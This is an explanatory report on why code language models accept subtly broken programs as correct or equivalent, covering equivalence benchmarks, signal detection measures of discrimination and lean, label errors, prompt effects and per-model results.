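# Over-acceptance in code language models: why they judge subtly broken programs as correct

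## What over-acceptance is and how to measure it

Over-acceptance is a language model's tendency to judge code "correct" or "equivalent" too readily, and so to accept broken programs. Such judgements are needed in ordinary software work, for instance when a developer restructures a function and wants to know whether it still does the same thing, or when one model reviews another model's code. Running the code on test inputs often gives an answer, but somebody must first build an environment to run it in, and a model can read code without one. Some models strongly show the opposite tendency, over-rejection.

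### One changed comparison

This Python function counts how many numbers in a list lie above a limit:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Now take a copy that is identical except that its fourth line reads `if v >= limit:`. For the list [2, 7, 9] and the limit 5, both versions return 2. For the list [2, 5, 9] and the same limit, the original returns 1 and the copy returns 2, because the copy also counts the 5. The two functions are therefore not equivalent, but an over-accepting model that is shown both and asked whether they behave the same answers yes. It may add that both count the values above the limit, which is true only of the original.

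Strong models rarely fail on pairs this small, so the toy example illustrates the error but is little evidence of how often they make it. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built the benchmark SeqCoBench from short Python functions and edits such as changing + to − or > to <. Most of the open models they tested did no better than simple text-overlap scores at telling equivalent pairs from altered ones. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, ran OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-o4-mini on 500 of those pairs, and it answered 97% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82% on longer contest programs that different people had written independently.

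### Functional equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. In Maveli and colleagues' terms, a program implements a mapping $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs, and equivalent programs implement the same mapping. Programs that share almost no code can be equivalent, as merge sort and insertion sort are, and a one-character difference can break equivalence, as it does between the two versions of `count_above`.

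Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs are valid. If the description of `count_above` ruled out values equal to the limit, the two versions would be equivalent. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,400 program pairs, adapts the standard definition to each kind of code. For contest programs, the problem description determines which inputs are valid. For programs that run on graphics processors, the benchmark disregards rounding errors, and for assembly code it compares only the contents of designated output registers. The prompt includes the definition that applies, so a model cannot fail merely by assuming a different one.

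No procedure can decide functional equivalence for every pair of programs and always finish. This follows from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. For any program P and input i, we can write a program T that runs P on i, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If P stops on i, T computes squares. If P runs forever, T never returns anything. T is therefore equivalent to an ordinary squaring function only if P stops on i, so an infallible equivalence checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

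That result rules out a single method that works for all pairs, but many individual pairs are still easy to decide. This is especially true of broken ones, because a single input that produces two different outputs disproves equivalence. The list [2, 5, 9] does this for `count_above`. Passing tests is much weaker evidence that two programs are equivalent. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated this in the lecture *On the reliability of programs* with a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications once, at $2^{14}$ per second, would take about 30,000 years. Any practical set of tests covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical inputs.

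Testing can sometimes show the absence of bugs. In the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be run on all of them. Tests can also complete a proof. If you divide the inputs into classes and prove that each class behaves uniformly, you only need to test one member of each. For `count_above`, every value is below, equal to or above the limit. The two versions agree on values below and above the limit, so only a value equal to it can distinguish them. Someone who judges the pair without running it has to find that case by reasoning.

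The asymmetry also affects benchmark answer keys. A "broken" label usually rests on an observed difference, while an "equivalent" or "correct" label often means only that no test has failed so far. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited a set of short Python and Java programs against the strongest public tests available and still found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Correcting the labels lowered the rate at which six current models refused correct code, when asked for only a verdict, from roughly 10% to 3.7%. Hidden defects make a model look stricter than it is, because the benchmark counts refusing a defective program as a mistake and accepting it as a success.

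### Two forms of the question

Researchers use two tasks to test how well models judge whether a program is correct. In the first, the model sees a program and a reference program assumed to be correct, and decides whether the two are equivalent. In the second, the model decides whether a single program meets a written description of what it should do.

The two forms of the question can have different right answers even for the same code. Many contest problems allow more than one right output, so two correct programs may print different things. Sun and colleagues checked 72 of GPT-o4-mini's persistent "errors" by hand and found 13 such cases. The answer key treated the two programs as equivalent because both were correct, but the model had good grounds for answering "not equivalent". A reference program specifies the intended behaviour exactly, but its resemblance to the program being judged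 could sway the model's verdict. A written description removes that cue but may leave the intended behaviour vague. Some studies combine the forms by supplying the problem description along with the pair of programs.

Results from one form do not carry over to the other. Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asked models to check programs against written requirements and found mainly over-rejection. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one benchmark when asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models, which accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. We can't infer from either result how the same models would do when given a reference program and a near-copy.

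### Four outcomes, and why accuracy hides them

Whichever form the question takes, each answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Model answers "equivalent" or "correct" | Model answers "not equivalent" or "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound program** | sound accepted (rate $H$) | sound refused (rate $1-H$) |
| **Broken program** | broken accepted (rate $F$) | broken refused (rate $1-F$) |

$F$ is the false acceptance rate, the share of broken programs that the model accepts. $1-H$ is the false rejection rate, the share of sound programs that it rejects. These names avoid the ambiguity of "false positive" and "false alarm". Jin and Chen call an accepted buggy program a "false positive", but someone who thinks of review as a search for bugs would use that term for a correct program flagged by mistake. Farrag uses "false alarm" for a correct program that a reviewer flags, but in the signal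 detection theory described below, it means a broken program that is accepted.

The two rates can differ widely. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false acceptance rate was above 75%.

Plain accuracy adds the two correct cells together and loses this information. On a balanced test, half sound and half broken, a model that always answers "equivalent" scores exactly 50%, the same as the average for random guessing. On a test with 90 sound programs and 10 broken ones, it scores 90%. Sun and colleagues found real examples of the balanced case. On the contest programs with renamed variables in EquiBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model from the French company Mistral, was right 51% of the time and Meta's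 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 52%, so they look like equally bad guessers. On pairs of human-written C++ programs, though, the Llama model was right on 54% of the equivalent pairs and 53% of the broken ones, which is close to guessing. Mistral-7B answered "equivalent" almost regardless of the code, so it was right on 100% of the equivalent pairs and 3% of the broken ones.

Sun and colleagues summarise the imbalance with a decision gap, which is accuracy on non-equivalent pairs minus accuracy on equivalent pairs, or $(1-F)-H$ in the notation above. A negative gap indicates over-acceptance, and a positive one indicates over-rejection. The gap is easy to compute, but it does not measure how well the model tells the two kinds of pair apart. A model that is always correct has a gap of zero, and so, on average, does one that guesses at random.

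### Separating discrimination from lean

Psychologists met the same problem decades ago when they asked people whether they had heard a faint tone. Signal detection theory separates how well a listener hears from how readily they say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how the theory models each decision. The observer has some evidence for "yes" and answers yes if it exceeds a threshold. When a language model judges code, the evidence is whatever makes a pair seem equivalent. Sound pairs produce more of it on average than broken pairs, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold sorts every pair correctly. Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more of both kinds. It can accept more sound pairs and fewer broken ones only if the distributions move further apart.

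Two numbers describe the situation:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The function $z$ takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies left of the centre, so $z(0.5)=0$. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so $z(0.84)\approx 1$, and by symmetry $z(0.16)\approx -1$.

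Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. If it is zero, the model cannot tell broken programs from sound ones. The lean, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point halfway between the two centres. A negative $c$ means a lean towards yes, which here is over-acceptance, and a positive $c$ means a lean towards no. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 have $z$ values of 1.5 and −0.5, which gives $d'=2$ and $c=-0.5$. These values indicate good discrimination and a mild lean towards yes.

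The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show this for a different decision, whether a model should call a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of example), 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold without significantly changing discrimination by training models to imitate versions of themselves with adjusted internal activations. Shifting the threshold does little for a model with $d'$ near zero.

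Sun and colleagues report the rates needed to calculate this for code. The table uses their results on pairs of one C++ program and one Java or Python program. The rates and the gap come from their paper, with $F$ as one minus the reported accuracy on non-equivalent pairs. Balanced accuracy, $d'$ and $c$ were calculated from those rates for this report.

| Model | $H$ | $F$ | Balanced accuracy | Decision gap | $d'$ | $c$ |
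|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.51 | −0.972 | 0.6 | −2.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.350 | 0.287 | 0.53 | +0.363 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 0.575 | 0.412 | 0.58 | +0.013 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.87 | +0.072 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

For GPT-o4-mini, $z(0.830)$ is 0.95 and $z(0.098)$ is −1.29. Their difference, $d'$, is about 2.2, and half their sum with the sign reversed, $c$, is about +0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two values are 2.58 and 2.00, so $d'$ is only about 0.6 and $c$ is about −2.3.

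Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-13B have nearly the same balanced accuracy but lean in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B has almost no lean and is still a poor judge, so a small gap (0.013 in its case) doesn't show that a model judges well. Under the theory's assumptions, moving each model's threshold to the neutral point would raise Llama-3.1-8B's score from 51% to about 61%, which is still poor. GPT-o4-mini would stay at 87%, because its remaining errors come almost entirely from limited discrimination.

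The gap and $c$ always have the same sign, since both are zero exactly when $H = 1-F$. Their sizes don't always correspond, because better discrimination shrinks the gap at a given threshold. With the same threshold but CodeLlama-13B's discrimination, GPT-o4-mini would have a gap of about 0.13 instead of 0.07.

A rising false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is becoming more biased towards yes. Between the easiest and the hardest contest problems, GPT-o4-mini's acceptance of broken same-language pairs rose from 5.5% to 33.3%, while its acceptance of equivalent pairs fell from 83.0% to 54.2%. These rates give a $d'$ of about 2.6 on the easiest problems and 0.5 on the hardest, but $c$ falls only from +0.3 to +0.2. The model lost most of its ability to tell the pairs apart, and it still leaned slightly towards rejecting them.

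### How far to trust the numbers

$d'$ is imprecise for models with acceptance rates near 0 or 1. If Llama-3.1-8B had accepted 99.0% of the equivalent pairs instead of 99.5%, its $d'$ would drop from 0.6 to 0.3. Mistral-7B's $d'$ can't be computed directly, because its acceptance rate on equivalent pairs appears as 1.000 and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) recommends adding 0.5 to each of the four counts before computing the rates. With about 1,000 equivalent and 2,000 broken pairs, that gives Mistral-7B a $d'$ of about 1.0. But the published rates behind the average have only two decimals, so the true rate could be 0.996, which would give a $d'$ of about 0.4. Mistral-7B's lean toward accepting is much less uncertain, since $c$ is below −2.4 in both cases.

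The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for sound and for broken pairs. If it isn't, $d'$ changes with the threshold even when the overlap stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes/no answers alone are not enough to test this assumption. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed for all three models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A $d'$ of 0.6 at an extreme threshold and 0.4 at a neutral one is therefore weak evidence of a difference in discrimination. The gap between either value and GPT-o4-mini's 2.2 is much stronger evidence. Graded answers, such as confidence ratings, would make it possible to measure discrimination without assuming equal spread.

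Finally, $c$ depends on the benchmark. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from yes/no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, so a value of zero on one benchmark isn't equivalent to zero on another. The same model can seem strict on a set where the two programs in each equivalent pair look very different, and lax on a set of near-copies. Comparisons of lean between models are therefore most reliable when every model has judged the same pairs.

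## Building the test: altered programs, labels and prompts

To measure false acceptance, researchers need programs they know are broken. They can flip an operator in a working function, apply a chain of edits, delete a statement the function needs, or collect human-written programs that failed their tests. Each method produces a different kind of mistake, so a low false acceptance rate on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

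### Operator flips

The simplest method changes one symbol. Maveli and colleagues used it to build SeqCoBench from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a public collection of 974 beginners' exercises, each with a solution and three tests. One MBPP function returns the larger of two numbers:

```python
def maximum(a, b):
    if a >= b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

SeqCoBench's rule for comparisons turns `>=` into `<=`, so the copy returns the smaller number. Other rules swap + with −, × with ÷, `and` with `or`, or `True` with `False`, each at the first place it applies. Software testers call such rules mutation operators. In mutation testing, they plant small faults in a program and count how many of the altered copies, or mutants, their tests detect.

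A single flip makes the two programs differ in one known place, so no unrelated difference can explain a wrong verdict. But the functions are short, averaging under eight lines in the sample Sun and colleagues drew, and the flips are crude. Turning `>=` into `<=` makes `maximum` wrong for any two unequal numbers. SeqCoBench has no rule that turns `>` into `>=`, so it leaves out boundary mistakes like the one in `count_above`.

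### Chains of edits

A lone flip is also easy to find by comparing the two texts line by line. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) therefore surrounds the fault with harmless changes. It applies a chain of one to five edits, drawn from a list of nine, to each of 418 MBPP functions. Four of the nine edits alter behaviour. The other five do not: renaming a variable, inserting an unused assignment, inserting an `if` block that never runs, swapping the two sides of a comparison, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. At most one edit in a chain alters behaviour, and no edit occurs twice, because a second flip could undo the first.

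Two of these edits, applied to the comparison in `maximum`, show why chains are harder:

| Edits | Resulting line | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| none | `if a >= b:` | the larger number |
| swap sides | `if b <= a:` | the larger number |
| flip | `if a <= b:` | the smaller number |
| flip, then swap sides | `if b >= a:` | the smaller number |

The last version swaps the variables, just as the harmless swap does, but keeps the original operator. A model has to interpret the comparison to detect that the function is broken.

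The procedure produced 67,658 pairs, of which 55,148 are broken. Saghatchian and colleagues tested models on a balanced subset of 4,500, with 450 sound and 450 broken pairs at each chain length. This lets them check whether harmless edits around a fault change the verdict. The edits look artificial. The renamed variable always becomes `VAR_0`, and the block that never runs checks whether `sum((13, 7, 11)) ^ 27` equals zero, which few developers would write.

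Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the benchmark CETBench from programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Each of its seven edit types has a sound and a broken twin. One type rewrites an `if`/`else` statement. The sound twin negates the condition and exchanges the two branches, while the broken twin negates the condition and leaves the branches where they were. Applied to `maximum`, they give:

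```python
# sound twin
if not a >= b:
    return b
else:
    return a

# broken twin
if not a >= b:
    return a
else:
    return b
```

The twins change about the same amount of text, so the size of the change doesn't reveal the label. Unlike SCRBench, CETBench allows several breaking edits in one chain. Some of these edits are easy to spot. For example, the broken twin of variable renaming gives one use of a variable a different name from the rest, which in Python often leaves an undefined name. When Oza and colleagues left this edit type out, GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the broken copies of a single program, down from 81.0%. The main test set draws on only eight contest problems, so its 4,800 pairs are much weaker evidence than 4,800 independent pairs would be.

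### Deleting live code

For one category of EquiBench, Li and colleagues generated random C programs, 541 lines long on average, and deleted code from them. Dead code has no effect on the program's state, and live code does. This short program, adapted from an example in the benchmark's prompt, contains both:

```c
char b[2];
static int c = 0;
int main() {
    if (&b[0] == &c) {
        c = 1;    /* dead: b and c have different addresses */
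    }
    c = 2;        /* live */
    return 0;
}
```

Deleting the `if` block changes nothing, but deleting `c = 2;` leaves `c` at 0. A tool based on the LLVM compiler labels the code dead or live, and the team confirmed the live labels by running the programs on random inputs.

Sound and broken pairs are both made by deleting code, so they look alike. To tell them apart, a model may have to track pointers through hundreds of lines. But the programs are random and have no recognisable purpose, so these pairs can't show whether a model accepts broken code because it recognises what the code is meant to do. The definition of equivalence is also unusually strict. The two programs must be in the same state at every corresponding point, so a pair can count as broken even if the final output is the same.

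### Failed contest submissions

Sun and colleagues used real human mistakes. Their dataset, PolyHuman, has 5,035 problems from CodeContests, a public collection of correct and incorrect contest solutions. For each problem they took two accepted programs and one failed program in each of C++, Java and Python. Two accepted programs form an equivalent pair, and an accepted and a failed program form a broken pair. Counting each combination of languages separately gives 15 types of pair, six equivalent and nine broken.

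Here is an invented example of a broken pair. The task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n can be as large as a billion:

```python
# accepted
n = int(input())
print(n * (n + 1) // 2)

# failed
k = int(input())
total = (1 + k) * k / 2
print(int(total))
```

The single slash produces a floating-point number, which can't represent every large integer exactly. The failed program is correct for small inputs, but for n = 999,999,998 it prints a number slightly different from the right answer, 499,999,998,500,000,001.

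This method comes closest of the four to what a code reviewer sees, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Nobody has marked where the fault lies, and two independently written programs differ in many harmless ways, so a wrong verdict doesn't show which difference misled the model. Sun and colleagues also label a submission incorrect if it fails for any reason, including running out of time. A program that adds the numbers one by one prints the right sum but could exceed the time limit. PolyHuman would then label it broken, although a model could reasonably call it functionally equivalent.

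### When resemblance gives away the label

To catch models that judge by appearance, Maveli and colleagues kept their broken copies as close as possible to the original text and made their equivalent copies as different as they could. But this means that close resemblance goes with the "broken" label. A model that accepts most of the copies with a flipped operator may be relying on resemblance, or it may detect the change but fail to work out its effect. Results on these copies alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A model that rejects every near-copy would also look skilled without understanding the code.

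The problem affects only part of SeqCoBench. In its test set, 1,705 of the 2,555 broken pairs consist of two unrelated MBPP programs, and a model that judges by appearance gets these right. An average over the whole set combines affected and unaffected pairs, so GPT-o4-mini's score of 97% on a random sample of 500 SeqCoBench pairs is weaker evidence that it can spot small edits. If the sample had the same mix as the test set, about two thirds of its broken pairs were unrelated programs.

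EquiBench's pairs in CUDA, a language for Nvidia's graphics processors, reverse the link between resemblance and label. In the equivalent pairs, a compiler has reorganised the same computation in two different ways, while the broken pairs come from different computations. A model that rejects anything unfamiliar-looking will therefore do well on the broken pairs and badly on the equivalent ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had this pattern, judging 90.5% of the broken pairs correctly but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so its low false acceptance rate is not evidence of how it judges subtly broken code. Li and colleagues tested a harder case by hand. They took a restructured program that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent and removed a command that makes threads wait for each other, so that some could read data before others had finished writing it. The model still answered "equivalent", and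 did so again when they removed another such command instead. This was only one program, but the main CUDA set contains no pairs of this kind.

The remedy is to cross the two factors, so that each level of resemblance includes both sound and broken programs. For `count_above`, the four versions could be:

| | Sound | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-copy** | rename `v` to `x` | change `>` to `>=` |
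| **Rewrite** | `return sum(v > limit for v in values)` | `return sum(v >= limit for v in values)` |

Both broken versions contain the same fault. A model that judges only by resemblance accepts both near-copies and rejects both rewrites, so its discrimination $d'$ is zero within each pair. If a model can tell correct programs from broken ones but is also swayed by resemblance, its threshold $c$ will be lower for near-copies than for rewrites. If rewriting mainly makes the code harder to follow, $d'$ will instead be lower for rewrites.

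CETBench contains all four combinations because Oza and colleagues applied both sound and breaking edits to two copies of one program and to pairs of independently written solutions. But independent solutions may use different algorithms, so those pairs may be harder to judge as well as less alike. SCRBench combines each label with different numbers of edits, which is a weaker version of the same design because even five edits leave the original algorithm in place.

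### Where the labels come from

Maveli and colleagues assigned each label according to the kind of edit, so every flip counts as broken. They note that they did not check whether the altered copies compile. Some flips, however, change nothing:

```python
def same_parity(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 2 == 0
```

For whole numbers, changing + to − here leaves every answer the same, because a + b and a − b differ by 2b and so are either both even or both odd. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant. If the answer key labels programs by the kind of edit, it marks this copy as broken, and a model that correctly answers "equivalent" is counted as making a false acceptance.

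Even a few such labels can distort the result. Suppose a model accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of broken ones, and one in twenty programs labeled broken is actually an equivalent mutant. The measured false acceptance rate is then $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. Equivalent mutants therefore exaggerate over-acceptance, which is the opposite of what hidden defects do.

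Tests can filter out equivalent mutants. Besides the two rules for chains given above, Saghatchian and colleagues require every edit to have its intended effect. To check this, they confirm that each edit changes the program's syntax tree and run the tests after each step, with a 30-second limit. The program must pass all tests before the breaking edit and fail at least one after it. Oza and colleagues also require a failed test for every breaking edit.

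Keeping only the altered programs that fail a test makes the "broken" labels reliable, but it also discards real faults that no test reaches, and MBPP has only three tests per function. The remaining faults are probably easier to spot than average, because a handful of tests can expose them. The "equivalent" labels are less certain because they rest on passed tests. EquiBench's assembly programs have stronger evidence, since a tool formally verified that the equivalent pairs match, but these programs average only 14 lines.

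PolyHuman's "equivalent" labels are based only on passed tests. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs, and it disagreed with the label at least twice on 81 of them. Nine of these disagreements disappeared when they asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, and they examined the other 72 by hand. The label was wrong in 17 of the 72. Thirteen of those came from problems with several valid outputs, as described earlier. In the other four, the model had correctly identified an input or a possible crash that distinguished two programs labeled equivalent.

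PolyHuman's error rate is at least 1.9%, or 17 faults in 900 pairs. It could be higher, because nobody checked the pairs on which the model and the key agreed. The team found the 17 faults by examining 72 pairs on which the two disagreed, so 17 out of 72 is not the error rate for the whole set.

By the team's descriptions, all 17 were pairs that were labelled equivalent in the key but that the model refused. Before the check, the model had persistently refused 35 of 360 equivalent pairs (9.7%) and accepted 46 of 540 broken ones (8.5%). Without the faulty labels, it refused 18 of 343 equivalent pairs (5.2%), which changes its apparent lean from slight over-rejection to slight over-acceptance. The numbers are too small to establish either lean, but they show that a model's measured lean can depend on the quality of the key.

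### What the prompt changes

Most of these studies force the model to choose between yes and no. Maveli and colleagues allowed it only three tokens (words or pieces of words), too few to work through an input. However, they also calculated a graded score by dividing the probability of "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". This score is better for measuring discrimination than a plain yes or no.

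In all five benchmarks, "yes" means "equivalent", so a model's general tendency to answer "yes" would look the same as over-acceptance. Researchers could separate the two by also asking whether any input makes the programs behave differently, so that "yes" means "not equivalent".

Sun and colleagues give the model a description of the problem for PolyHuman, as Li and colleagues do for their contest pairs. The other three benchmarks don't. A description saves the model from guessing which inputs are valid, but it also lets the model check each program against the task without comparing the two programs directly. Oza and colleagues ask whether the programs "solve the same problem", and then explain that this means identical outputs for any input. The first phrase might encourage a model to accept a faulty sorting program, because the program is still an attempt at sorting.

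They also told the models what kinds of edit to expect and gave sound and broken examples of each. Mistral-7B became better at rejecting broken pairs but worse at accepting sound ones, as if its threshold for acceptance had risen, while GPT-4o simply did worse.

Solved examples can shift the threshold too. Saghatchian and colleagues' standard prompt includes one in which `index + 1` has become `index - 1`, with the answer "NO". With this prompt, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano accepted only 11.64% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 99.33% of the broken ones, for an overall accuracy of 55.49%. Without the example, it accepted 31.16% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 98.22% of the broken ones, and accuracy rose to 64.69%. By the formulas given earlier, $c$ fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 and $d'$ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, so removing the example mainly made the threshold less strict.

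This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "NO", because removing the example also removed its code, and the new prompt still included a line reading "NO" to illustrate the answer format. A run with a "YES" example would have been more informative. The effect also depends on the model. When the much larger Qwen3-235B could reason first, it was right more than 99% of the time with or without the example. A balanced set of examples can still bias the answers. When Oza and colleagues showed models four equivalent and four broken pairs, the models shifted towards "yes".

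Some answers contain no clear verdict. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract verdicts from free-form answers and assigned a random verdict when GPT-4o found none. Saghatchian and colleagues count such answers as wrong. Suppose a strict model gives no clear verdict on 10% of broken programs and accepts 2% of the rest. Random assignment raises its false acceptance rate to 6.8%, and counting the unclear answers as wrong raises it to 11.8%, although the model never accepted those extra programs. It is better to report unclear answers separately. They may also be more common on hard pairs, because SCRBench cuts responses off at 4,000 tokens and counts a verdict only if it is on the last line.

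### Repeated runs

GPT-o4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 162 of Sun and colleagues' 900 pairs (18%) over three runs with the same prompt. If a model accepts a given pair with probability $p$, and its runs are independent, three runs disagree with probability $3p(1-p)$ and two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 18% over three runs implies about 12% over two. In an experiment that alters programs and counts how many verdicts change, about 12% of verdicts would therefore change even if the alterations had no effect. Such experiments need a repeat run on the unaltered programs for comparison.

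Not every model is this unstable. Oza and colleagues collected five answers per pair from three small open models, with random sampling switched on, and usually got the same verdict all five times. Majority voting did not significantly improve accuracy. Stable answers aren't necessarily correct, since a model that always answers yes is also perfectly stable.

### A minimal protocol

A small version of a crossed test needs only a Python environment and access to a model:

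1. Choose 100 short functions whose valid inputs you can state exactly. For each one, write a sound near-copy, a broken near-copy, a sound rewrite and a broken rewrite, with the same fault in both broken versions. Pair each version with the original, which gives 400 pairs.
2. Run both programs in each pair on several thousand valid inputs, including boundary values. Keep a broken version only if you find an input on which the outputs differ, and save that input. Discard any "sound" version that ever differs. Keep crashes and timeouts in a separate group.
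3. Write a prompt that defines equivalence and states the valid inputs, without solved examples. Randomise which program comes first. Ask whether the two are equivalent and, in a separate query, whether any valid input makes their outputs differ.
4. Run each query three times, for 2,400 queries in total. Count unreadable answers as a category of their own.
5. Calculate $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$ separately for near-copies and rewrites, and for each wording of the question. The four versions of a function aren't independent, so resample whole functions when you estimate the uncertainty. With 100 pairs in a cell, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a small difference between near-copies and rewrites could easily be chance.

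## Which models over-accept, by family, size and generation

Small open models released in 2023 and 2024 over-accept the most. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B judged almost any two programs equivalent when both were attempts at the same contest problem. (7B means 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Most of the newer or larger models tested tend to reject too many pairs instead, some slightly and some strongly. The direction of the error also depends on the pairs tested. Llama-3.1-8B accepts nearly every pair in one benchmark and rejects nearly every pair in part of another.

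### Nine models on the same pairs

Sun and colleagues gave nine models pairs drawn from the same 500 contest problems, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the code. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly, averaged over the combinations of C++, Java and Python.

| Model | Equivalent, same language | Broken, same language | Equivalent, two languages | Broken, two languages |
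|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98 | 5 | 99 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98 | 3 | 98 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 69 | 49 | 70 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59 | 49 | 61 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 55 | 67 | 57 | 60 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 82 | 88 | 83 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 93 | 63 | 90 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38 | 67 | 33 | 70 |

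The first three models accepted at least 95% of the broken pairs. CodeLlama-7B accepted 98% of the equivalent pairs and 97% of the broken ones, so its verdict carries almost no information. One sentence in the paper describes the Llama models as leaning towards "not equivalent", but its tables show the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.2-3B over-accept mildly, but the Llama model over-accepts in Python and over-rejects in Java. It accepted 78% of the equivalent pairs and 72% of the broken ones when both programs were in Python, compared with 44% and 34% when both were in Java. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is balanced only when the two programs are in different languages, and rejects somewhat too many pairs when they are in the same one.

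GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and CodeLlama-13B both over-reject. On pairs of programs in two languages, their thresholds are nearly the same ($c$ is about +0.5), but discrimination ($d'$) is about 1.6 for GPT-OSS-20B and only 0.1 for CodeLlama-13B. CodeLlama-13B rejects 67% of equivalent pairs and 70% of broken ones, so its rejections are very weak evidence that a program is broken, while those from GPT-OSS-20B are real evidence.

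An average over all nine models is misleading because three extreme models skew it. On same-language pairs, the nine models together accepted roughly 74% of the equivalent pairs and refused only 47% of the broken ones, which looks like a general tendency to over-accept. The six less extreme models accepted 61% of the equivalent pairs and refused 69% of the broken ones.

### Size

Sun and colleagues' results include two sizes of model from each of three families. CodeLlama goes from over-accepting at 7B to over-rejecting at 13B, with $c$ moving from about −2.0 to +0.5 on pairs in two languages. Its discrimination stays near 0.1, so the larger model is no better a judge. Qwen2.5-Coder goes from mild over-acceptance at 7B to balance at 14B, with slightly better discrimination. The 8B Llama model, by contrast, is much more biased than the 3B one, but the two come from different releases, so size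 isn't the only difference between them.

On EquiBench, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size in three families:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 55.3% (8B), 60.3% (70B) | 63.9% (405B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.6% (7B) | 63.8% (72B) |
| Mixtral | 56.1% (8x7B) | 60.1% (8x22B) |

We can't infer from rising accuracy whether a model tends to over-accept or over-reject. On a balanced test, accuracy $A$ is the average of $H$ and $1-F$, so it determines only the difference $H-F = 2A-1$. The decision gap, $(1-F)-H$, can lie anywhere between $-2(1-A)$ and $+2(1-A)$. At Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy of 63.9%, the gap could be anywhere from −0.72, where the model accepts every equivalent pair and 72% of the broken ones, to +0.72, where it rejects every broken pair and 72% of the equivalent ones.

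The limits narrow as accuracy rises, so a high score caps over-acceptance even when a study doesn't report separate rates for equivalent and broken pairs. At 95% accuracy, neither error rate can exceed 10%, and the gap can't exceed 0.10 in either direction.

Larger models were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Llama-3.1 accepted 1% of the equivalent assembly pairs in EquiBench at 8B parameters and 68.5% at 405B. In the CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder results, the larger model accepted less.

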